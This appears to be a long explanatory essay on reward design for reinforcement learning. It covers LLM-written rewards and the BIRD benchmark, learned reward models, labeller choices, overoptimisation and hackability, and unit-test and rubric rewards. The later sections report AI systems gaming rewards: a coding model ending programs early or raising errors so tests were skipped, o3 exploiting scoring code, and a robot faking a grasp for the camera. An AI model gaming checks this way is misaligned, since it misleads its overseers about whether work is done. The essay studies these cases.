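Dozens of variations on Eureka followed, each tested with its own models, tasks and training budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark for comparing them fairly. BIRD includes 14 published methods rebuilt in one program, so methods that make the same choice run the same code.

They compared six of these methods on 21 simulated tasks from four suites: Meta-World, where a robot arm does jobs such as opening a drawer; Gym MuJoCo, where simple bodies learn to move or balance; Assistax, where a robot assists a person; and HumanoidBench, where a humanoid walks or crawls. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Five of the methods tested eight rewards in each of five rounds, so each of their searches trained 40 policies.

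REvolve, which evolves several separate groups of rewards, did best on three of the suites, and RDA did best on HumanoidBench. None of the other methods consistently beat another by a clear margin. CARD trained only about a tenth as much as the rest and did worse, but by less than the researchers would have expected.

Most of the improvement came early. In one Eureka search on a button-pressing task, the first eight rewards produced policies with success rates from 0 to 89 per cent, so picking the best of them was a large gain. The researchers think later rounds added less because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and the language model mainly adjusts the weights in those rounds instead of changing the structure. Eureka's feedback probably encourages this, because statistics on the existing terms can show that one is too large but can't directly show that another is missing.

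To see how the rewards changed, the researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward supplied with the task, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means two rewards have the same best policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On Meta-World, Eureka's rewards stayed about 0.2 from the reference, and no method's average distance rose by more than 0.06 over five rounds. These results are consistent with small adjustments but don't prove that the changes were small, because two very different rewards can be equally far from a third. The distance also had almost no overall relationship with how well the policies performed.

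Revision does help on some harder tasks. In another test, Eureka wrote 16 rewards for each of ten Meta-World tasks, either all at once or in smaller batches with feedback in between. The batch size made little difference on seven tasks. On the other three, including fitting a peg into a hole, writing all 16 at once did worst.

### Thirty design choices and a short search

Researchers have proposed many ways to improve this loop. The BIRD team tested 30 of them, including some of their own, by adding each to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. They used nine tasks and five runs for each combination. Only four choices clearly helped:

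- **Keep the best checkpoint.** Training saves several versions of a policy. The search judges the version that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last one.
- **Summarise the feedback.** The language model receives a summary of the results instead of the full record.
- **Rank by success.** The search selects rewards by whether the policy does the task.
- **Remember four turns.** The language model can see the last four turns of the search when it writes the next reward.

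The choices with no clear benefit included tips on reward engineering, the environment's source code, and repeated ratings by a judge. With 30 tests, about one choice could look helpful by chance, so the exact list of helpful choices is less certain than the finding that most choices made little difference.

The researchers then looked for a better method by trial and error. They started from RDA and tried 24 versions on four Meta-World tasks, changing one choice or a linked group of choices each time. They stopped at a version whose success rate was 0.21 higher than RDA's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and called it ERA-U. It makes five additions to RDA:

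- The language model describes its design before writing the code.
- The search keeps the best checkpoint.
- The judge gives ratings on a continuous scale.
- The judge receives measurements of the robot's state along with the images.
- A new reward replaces the old one only if it does better.

A second method, ERA-S, differs only in ranking rewards by the reference reward, or by success on Meta-World, instead of by the judge's rating. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second in an overall ranking of the eight methods. Both kept their places when the researchers left out the seven tasks used during development.

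This is good evidence that a short search can find a better method, but it doesn't show which changes were responsible. To save computing time, most of the 24 versions trained only 24 to 30 policies per search. ERA-U trained 40, the same number as RDA, so a larger budget doesn't explain its lead over RDA. But the version it was built on led RDA by only 0.01, and the final step added the best-checkpoint rule, removed early stopping and restored the full budget together.

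The researchers also used their own judgement to choose which version to build on next. They tuned the program that writes the rewards much as an engineer tunes a reward function.

### High scores for strange behaviour

Two BIRD authors rated 257 video clips to check whether high-scoring policies did what people wanted. The clips included 67 learned policies for walking and crawling on HumanoidBench. Nine of these policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward needed to count as a success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed their limbs wildly as they moved.

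Reinforcement learning sometimes finds odd ways to do a task, so the researchers checked whether the training had caused the odd behaviour. They wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much of the reference reward as the learned policies. The fault was therefore in the reference reward, which people had written. A program that selects rewards by such a score will favour those that lead to behaviour exploiting it.

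In Assistax, one policy scored well on the reference reward for scratching an itch on a patient's arm. But at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with over 3 kN of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on Assistax's second reward, which is meant to represent human preferences. A search guided by that reward might have rejected the policy.

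Two raters can't represent the public, and these two knew the study's purpose, although they couldn't see which method had produced each clip. But two raters are enough to judge that hopping backwards is a strange way to walk. Of the 75 clips they gave high marks for completing the task, only 11 got very low marks for naturalness.

### What a judge can see

A vision-language model can detect a thrown package even if nobody wrote a rule against throwing, but it can't detect a force of 3 kN from video. Human raters were also limited by what they could see. Their ratings of completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's own score on Meta-World, where they could see whether a drawer was open, but at only 0.36 on Assistax, where they often couldn't tell whether a tool was touching the patient.

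The BIRD researchers also compared the model judge's ratings with the benchmark scores. For poor policies, the judge's ratings were about as close to the benchmark as the human ratings. For the best policies, the judge's ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, on a 0-to-1 scale, while the human ratings differed by about 0.23. A search guided by the judge may therefore stop improving once its policies are fairly good, because the judge can no longer distinguish the better ones. The judge also rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers discovered only by looking at the clips.

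Even so, ERA-U, which relied on the judge throughout its searches, ranked above every published method that used a benchmark score. One addition was showing the judge measurements of the robot's state, which seems a sensible way to capture what the camera misses. But someone still has to decide which measurements to include, and if they leave out contact force, a policy that hurts the patient can look gentle to the judge.

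### Where the human judgement goes

When a program searches for the reward, people use their judgement to set the task description and the score rather than the reward's terms and weights. Mathewson wants people to stop writing rewards, but he expects rewards to keep coming from human judgements of behaviour.

Take the robot that collects drink cans, and suppose a search has found two rewards for it. Under reward A, the robot brings in 20 cans a day but needs one rescue. Under reward B, it brings in 12 and needs none. The program has to choose by a score:

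| Score | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's: cans − 3 × rescues | 17 | 12 |
| Colleague's: cans − 30 × rescues | −10 | 12 |

The search selects A if it uses the designer's score, and B if it uses the score of the colleague who has to rescue the robot. The designer and the colleague still disagree about the value of her time, as they did when the designer wrote the reward by hand. Someone would still have to choose between 3 and 30, even if the program searched thousands of rewards.

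When a language model is the judge, users make the same kind of choice in words. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) had users describe the behaviour they wanted or give a few examples of it. After each run, a language model judged whether the agent had behaved that way, and its answer became the reward. They give the example of a salary negotiation, where a mother who needs a living wage may want a stubborn agent, while a new employee who wants a good relationship with the company may prefer a flexible one.

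This lets people who can't program say what they want, but it still takes trial and error. For one group of games, Kwon and colleagues adjusted the wording of their instructions on one game until the model's answers were accurate, then used that wording on the others. They say it's unclear how much of this adjustment a model needs before it can reliably infer what a user wants.

### Is a score easier to write?

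Defenders of automated search can reply that a score is much easier to write than a dense reward. Eureka's score for opening a cabinet was a single line:

score = 1 if the door has moved past 0.39, otherwise 0

A score like this only has to measure success, not guide an untrained robot towards the handle, so it needs no hints about how to do the task. The Hungry Thirsty experts had a clear metric from the start, but most of them still wrote a reward that failed in some layouts. The OpenAI team that trained a system to play the video game Dota also had an obvious score: whether the system won. According to Mathewson, they still had experts choose and weight many signals from the game, because training on wins and losses alone was about ten times slower.

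A score applies to a finished run, so it can also express preferences that a weighted sum can't, such as judging a car by the lower of its totals for safety and speed. The program, rather than the designer, would have to find a reward that teaches the car to drive that way.

This reply is convincing when success is easy to recognise, but weaker when people care about how the robot does the task. Eureka's score for a running humanoid measured the distance it gained, not its safety or how natural its gait was. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with a person's plain-language comments on how the humanoid ran. They then showed 20 students videos of the resulting runner and the runner trained with Eureka's highest-scoring reward. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human comments, even though it was a bit slower.

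BIRD only partly tests the reply. On Meta-World, the methods that used a score could rely on a simple record of success. On the other 11 of the 21 tasks, they ranked policies by the reference reward, which was usually a handwritten dense reward. A designer who has to write a dense reward before the search can start still has to do the difficult part herself.

Driving would be harder still. The usual driving score in CARLA gives a car more for crashing halfway along its route than for staying parked, so a program that selected rewards by that score would choose one that led to the crash over one that kept the car parked. One more line of code would correct this, but the designer would also have to choose a number for how much risk to a cyclist is acceptable to save a passenger a minute, and the program would use that number to judge every reward it tried.

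## Does a learned reward escape the faults of a written one?

A team can learn a driving reward by showing people pairs of drives and fitting the reward to their choices, so it doesn't have to write down how much risk to a cyclist is worth accepting to save a passenger a minute. But suppose the team asks 60 passengers, who all pick the faster drive, and 40 cyclists, who all pick the more cautious one. Pooling the answers under the Bradley–Terry model gives the faster drive a return higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.4, and a policy that maximises this reward always drives fast. With 40 passengers and 60 cyclists, the difference would be −0.4 and the car would always drive cautiously.

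Nobody wrote a weight in either case, but the team decided the outcome when it chose whom to ask. The answers also leave out how much each person cares, since a cyclist who fears for her life and a mildly impatient passenger each supply one choice.

### What designers still decide

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, list questions that the developers of language models seldom answer about their learned rewards. Developers in that field call a learned reward a reward model. It is usually a language model that they have adapted to give a piece of text a score. Lambert and colleagues ask who the labellers are, whether they follow their instructions or their own values, whether their disagreements are noise or information, and how the language model underneath affects the scores. Most of the decisions behind these questions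 have a counterpart in a hand-written reward:

| What someone has to settle | In a written reward | In a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| What can count | The attributes | The model to fit and the inputs it receives |
| Which situations matter | The cases the designer thinks of | The examples that labellers see |
| Whose judgement counts | The designer's | That of the people the designer hires |
| What "better" means | The weights | The instructions and the question |
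| How choices reveal values | Not needed | The assumed model of choice |
| What to do about conflict | The weights again | The rule for combining answers |

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, partly for how closely the contractors' answers agreed with their own, then wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about hard cases. They acknowledge that they were therefore aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

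*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls this use of labellers "extension". The labellers apply the designers' views to more cases than the designers have time for, and the designers can overrule any answer they dislike. Labellers can instead supply evidence, for example about what a community finds offensive, or have authority to settle the matter as representatives of the public. Coyne points out that a common quality check, testing labellers against answers that the designers wrote, makes sense only for extension. A team that used it while trying to learn what the public thinks would exclude labellers for disagreeing with the designers, although it most needs to hear from them.

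The rule for combining labellers' answers also depends on what the designer thinks their disagreement means. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) observes that most methods treat all the answers as if they came from one person. Its own method multiplies both returns in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number β, which is higher for a labeller who picks the better option more reliably.

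If A is worth 1 more than B, a careful labeller with β = 3 picks A 95 per cent of the time, and a hurried one with β = 0.5 picks it 62 per cent of the time. A program that assumes β = 1 for everyone would infer a gap of 3 from the first labeller's answers and 0.5 from the second's. If the careful labeller judged comparisons about safety and the hurried one judged comparisons about comfort, the program would give safety six times the weight of comfort, even though the true gaps were equal.

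Barnett and colleagues correct for this by using each labeller's own β, and show that the less reliable labeller is sometimes better to ask, because occasional mistakes reveal how close two options are in value. But their method assumes that every β is known in advance and that all the labellers have the same values. It corrects for carelessness but not for differences in values, so it would treat the cyclists in the opening example as passengers who keep making mistakes.

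### Measuring the effect of those decisions

A reward model's scores depend a good deal on the model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. It ranked possible one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", by the score each reward model gave them. The Llama group ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma group did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. Among each reward model's ten top-scoring words, the Gemma group averaged five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama group averaged 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement.

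In earlier work, Christian and colleagues compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same human preferences. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one based on Llama to versions of "Freedom". Because the preferences were the same, the difference came from the starting models, which already differed in this way before the preference training. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from both families on identical data, and report that the effect was repeatable and "surprisingly durable". One-word answers are a narrow test, since a reward model normally scores whole replies. But the result contradicts an assumption that Lambert and colleagues had found in the usual practice, that a reward model contains only the preferences in its training data.

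What labellers see on the screen also changes their answers. In the delivery-van game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed 39 people the total reward of each clip, 43 people its regret, and 42 people neither. Each group that saw a number made choices that fitted it better than the third group's did, though nobody was told to use it. For most sample sizes, the rewards learned from those choices also led to near-optimal driving more often. Real designers can't show these numbers because they have no true reward to calculate them from, but what they choose to show can still affect the labellers' answers.

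There is less evidence that wording affects people's ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) includes a survey in which 15 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 1 to 100. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning moved the average rating by 17.7 points, but the survey tested only two pairs of prompts, and the shift was statistically significant for only one.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured most thoroughly how labellers and designers' choices affect the trained system, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies from a language model on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The participants gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompts and replies, all related to gender. Raters of the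 same reply disagreed in 85 per cent of cases. Men rated the replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

The researchers then trained seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic replies than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046. The way the researchers combined conflicting ratings had a larger effect:

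| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Switching from majority vote to keeping every rating changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice as much as switching from men's ratings to women's. Training on the original five-point ratings, instead of dropping the neutral ones and reducing the rest to agree or disagree, changed it by 0.044. Even with a balanced group of labellers, a developer's choice of how to process the ratings could therefore change the outcome more than the labellers' gender did.

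Some of the differences in the table may come from the amount of data. Only about 260 of the 1,761 cases would have had unanimous ratings, so the version trained on those alone probably had far less to learn from. The amount of data can't explain why averaging did better than a majority vote, since both reduce each case to one rating. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the results and agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but a study of how people disagree over toxicity needs more than one judge. The researchers also mostly used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model to fit people's preferences without building a separate reward model, so they measured the effect on behaviour directly and the effect on a learned reward only indirectly.

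### Where a learned reward goes wrong

Learning a reward should remove many designer errors, such as those in the Hungry Thirsty experiment, but labellers make mistakes of their own. Common ones, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), include preferring longer answers, which look more helpful, and preferring fluent answers that are wrong. Similarly, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, and was rewarded for appearing to grasp it.

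A reward model can also be wrong where no labeller made a mistake, because training takes the policy to situations that the labellers never saw. Suppose they compare answers of 100 to 300 words and pick the longer one 73 per cent of the time when it is 100 words longer, because it usually covers more. A straight line fitted to those choices gives one point for every 100 words. A 300-word answer gets 3 points and a rambling 3,000-word answer gets 30, although nobody has judged an answer of that length. Neural networks don't extrapolate this simply, but they still assign some score to text unlike their training data, and nothing in the data corrects a bad score.

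Training makes this worse because it searches for high scores. If a thousand answers are equally good and a reward model's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring answer will on average score about 3.2 points too high, and its whole lead over the others will be error. With only ten answers, the excess would be about 1.5. So a reward model may be accurate on typical answers but badly wrong about the ones a strong optimiser finds.

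Christiano and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by collecting new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed. These comparisons help when people can see in the clips that the behaviour is bad, but they wouldn't have helped with the grasping robot unless someone had looked from another angle.

### Too much of a good score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the damage grows as optimisation continues. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

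They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score changed by about

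gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of 10 answers gains 0.83 and keeping the best of 150 gains 1.0. Keeping the best of 60,000 gains only 0.66, so most of the extra search does harm. For reinforcement learning, ln d replaces the second d in the formula, but the score again rises and then falls. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, held up better.

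The gold model was itself a learned reward, so the experiment did not measure the effect of human mistakes such as favouring long answers. The decline came entirely from the gap between each proxy and the gold model it imitated. If real people supplied the labels, their errors would add to the decline.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall with direct preference optimisation and related methods, sometimes before completing one pass through the training data.

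Developers now plan training to limit exploitation of the learned reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, puts the stage that uses a learned reward last, so the policy has less time to exploit it. It also subtracts a penalty proportional to an answer's length, a hand-written term that corrects a known weakness of the learned reward.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

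Skalse and colleagues asked whether any imperfect reward can be safe, however hard a program optimises it. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under the true reward and the proxy. If no such pair of policies exists, switching to a policy with a higher expected return under the proxy can never lower the expected return under the true reward.

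Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is safe, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because whenever one set of rooms earns more than another under this proxy, it is worth at least as much to the owner.

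A proxy that is safe by luck can become unsafe if the value of one room changes. Suppose an owner values two rooms at 1 and 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, while the proxy gives 1 for each. This pair is also safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3 to the owner, cleaning it alone is worth more than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2.5 together, yet the proxy still ranks cleaning the two rooms higher.

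The main theorem says that the safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Return to the proxy that leaves out the kitchen, and compare these two policies:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the attic 90 per cent of the time and the kitchen always | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy now favours the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy can be hacked in this way unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help. With a finite list of policies, safe and useful proxies always exist, though finding one may require knowing the true reward.

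The theorem applies whether a person wrote the proxy or a program learned it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They suggest using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before anyone relies on it. The same advice would suit the driving rewards in the audit.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is strict. A single pair of policies in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if the two differ trivially or no training run would ever reach them. The robot with the 90 per cent policy, for example, is not a disaster. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often training will go wrong. They also note that developers had so far usually avoided reward hacking by taking some care.

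### Going back to written checks

Language-model developers use both kinds of reward, often on the same model, so their experience is the best available comparison. For some tasks they can replace the reward model with a rule. A program checks the final answer to a maths problem against the known answer, or runs the model's code through unit tests, short programs that check what the code returns for chosen inputs.

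The Chinese company DeepSeek chose rules for the reasoning training of its R1 models in 2025. The rules rewarded correct answers and a required format. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the process. DeepSeek still used reward models for general requests, where no rule can distinguish a helpful reply from an unhelpful one. A later version of the paper says that it did so only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps of the final stage, because more steps could lead to reward hacking. *Rufus-Air* describes the same precaution.

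A rule of this kind follows the textbook advice to reward the result. The reward is sparse, but a language model that already solves some of the problems gets enough successes to learn from. Persuasive writing can't earn a reward for a wrong number. Because the rule has no weights for safety or comfort, people have less to disagree about.

But a unit test covers only the inputs that somebody thought of. If three tests check a sorting function, a program that stores the three expected answers passes all of them without sorting anything. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained on coding tasks with such tests. The model found two tricks that worked across the training environments. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip them. Both became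 common during training, until the researchers found them and repaired the environments.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported similar behaviour from finished models in June 2025. OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set. METR thinks the rate was higher on the research tasks partly because the model could read the scoring code. People who favour written rewards value them because anyone can read them, but this may also make them easier for a capable model to exploit.

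### Tests that reject good answers

Written checks can also reject correct work. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had long used to compare models. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. It also audited a second coding benchmark that year and judged about 30 per cent of its 731 tasks to be broken.

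The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems that OpenAI had picked out as most likely to be faulty. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 16 per cent. These are also evaluation tests, so the audits don't directly measure the rewards that any company trains on. But experts had already screened this set, so tests that developers produce in bulk for training seem unlikely to be better.

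If a test of this kind were used as a reward, a correct program would get no reward, and training would push the model towards whatever unstated detail the test required. This is a clear case of designer error, and the fix is simple because a programmer can read the test, find the line that checks for that detail and delete it.

### Principles and rubrics

A third approach combines written and learned rewards. A few people describe a good answer in ordinary language, and a language model judges each answer against that description. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. One model chooses the better of two answers according to a written principle, and its choices replace human labels in training the reward model.

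The text is short enough for anyone to read, but reading it doesn't settle how to apply it. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, imagine a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. Three reasonable principles for the answer are to be accurate, to refer people to experts and to avoid making patients anxious. An answer that lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possibilities may be accurate but make the user anxious. The list doesn't rank the principles, so whoever ranks them decides which answer is preferred. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) compares the work of applying such principles with a judge's interpretation of the law.

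Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of how its training handled this. The model drew one principle from the list for each comparison, and saw every principle many times during training. The number of principles on a subject therefore acts as a weight. If all principles are equally likely to be drawn, four about harm and one about privacy would give harm four times as many comparisons as privacy. A reader could count the principles but might not realise that the number matters.

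Buyl and colleagues examined two public sets of human safety preferences and found that labellers had wide discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Given the same comparisons, leading language models set different priorities from the labellers. Reward models trained on the human choices came closer to the labellers' priorities. Having a language model apply the principles therefore replaces the labellers' discretion with discretion that comes from the model's own training.

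A model may also predict poorly how much people disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) finds that when people's views vary widely, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers predict disagreement worse with that reasoning than without it. This may be because such training teaches them that each question has one right answer.

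A rubric is more specific than a principle. It lists what an answer to one question should contain, with points for each item, and a model grades the answer against the list. For HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations and gave each one a positive or negative number of points. HealthBench is an evaluation, but developers can also use rubrics like these for training. Such a rubric is a hand-written reward function with weighted attributes that a language model measures.

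Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, and they know more about medicine than engineers do. Patients might still score a frank warning and a gentle one differently than physicians would. For Constitutional AI, Anthropic's researchers wrote the original principles and described their selection as ad hoc, made for research purposes. They said a wider group should rewrite the principles for real use. A later project, Collective Constitutional AI, took suggestions from the public.

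### What learning does to each fault

On subjectivity, learning gives a designer a practical way to include other people's judgements, which a formula in code doesn't, but the designer still decides whether those judgements change anything. Coyne argues that for labellers to have real authority, they should be a random or representative sample of the public, and developers have to accept even the decisions they disagree with. A team that hires labellers because they agree with it only collects more of its own opinions. Even a team that accepts every answer has to choose a starting model, a rating scale and a rule for resolving conflicting answers, and experiments by Ali and colleagues suggest that these choices can affect the result more than the differences between the groups consulted.

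Error depends more on the task. When people can recognise success but can't write a formula for it, as with a backflip or a helpful reply, a learned reward avoids mistakes that a designer would probably make. But it also picks up the labellers' mistakes and adds errors in cases nobody labelled, which a policy is more likely to reach the longer it trains. A written rule is usually safer when a program can check the answer, so DeepSeek's decision to use one was sensible. The failures of a written rule tend to be specific bugs, such as a way to skip the tests, which a developer can fix once they are found. Fixing an equivalent fault in a reward model means collecting more labels and retraining it, and the new version may still have a similar fault elsewhere.

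The clearest loss is therefore that a learned reward is harder to inspect. Knox and colleagues could find the roundabout reward's fault by reading that a collision carried a 10-point penalty and doing the arithmetic on the other terms. A reward model has no line that states the penalty for a collision. An auditor could compare the model's scores for a recording of a crash and one of a parked car, but would learn only about those two recordings. Researchers had to search a whole vocabulary to show that one reward model favoured "Love" and another "Freedom".

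Even that search was possible only because the developers had released the reward models. Lambert and colleagues wrote in 2023 that few companies did. They point out that anyone can test a private chatbot for faults by typing to it, but outsiders cannot test the reward model used to train it, which the company may reuse to train its next chatbot.
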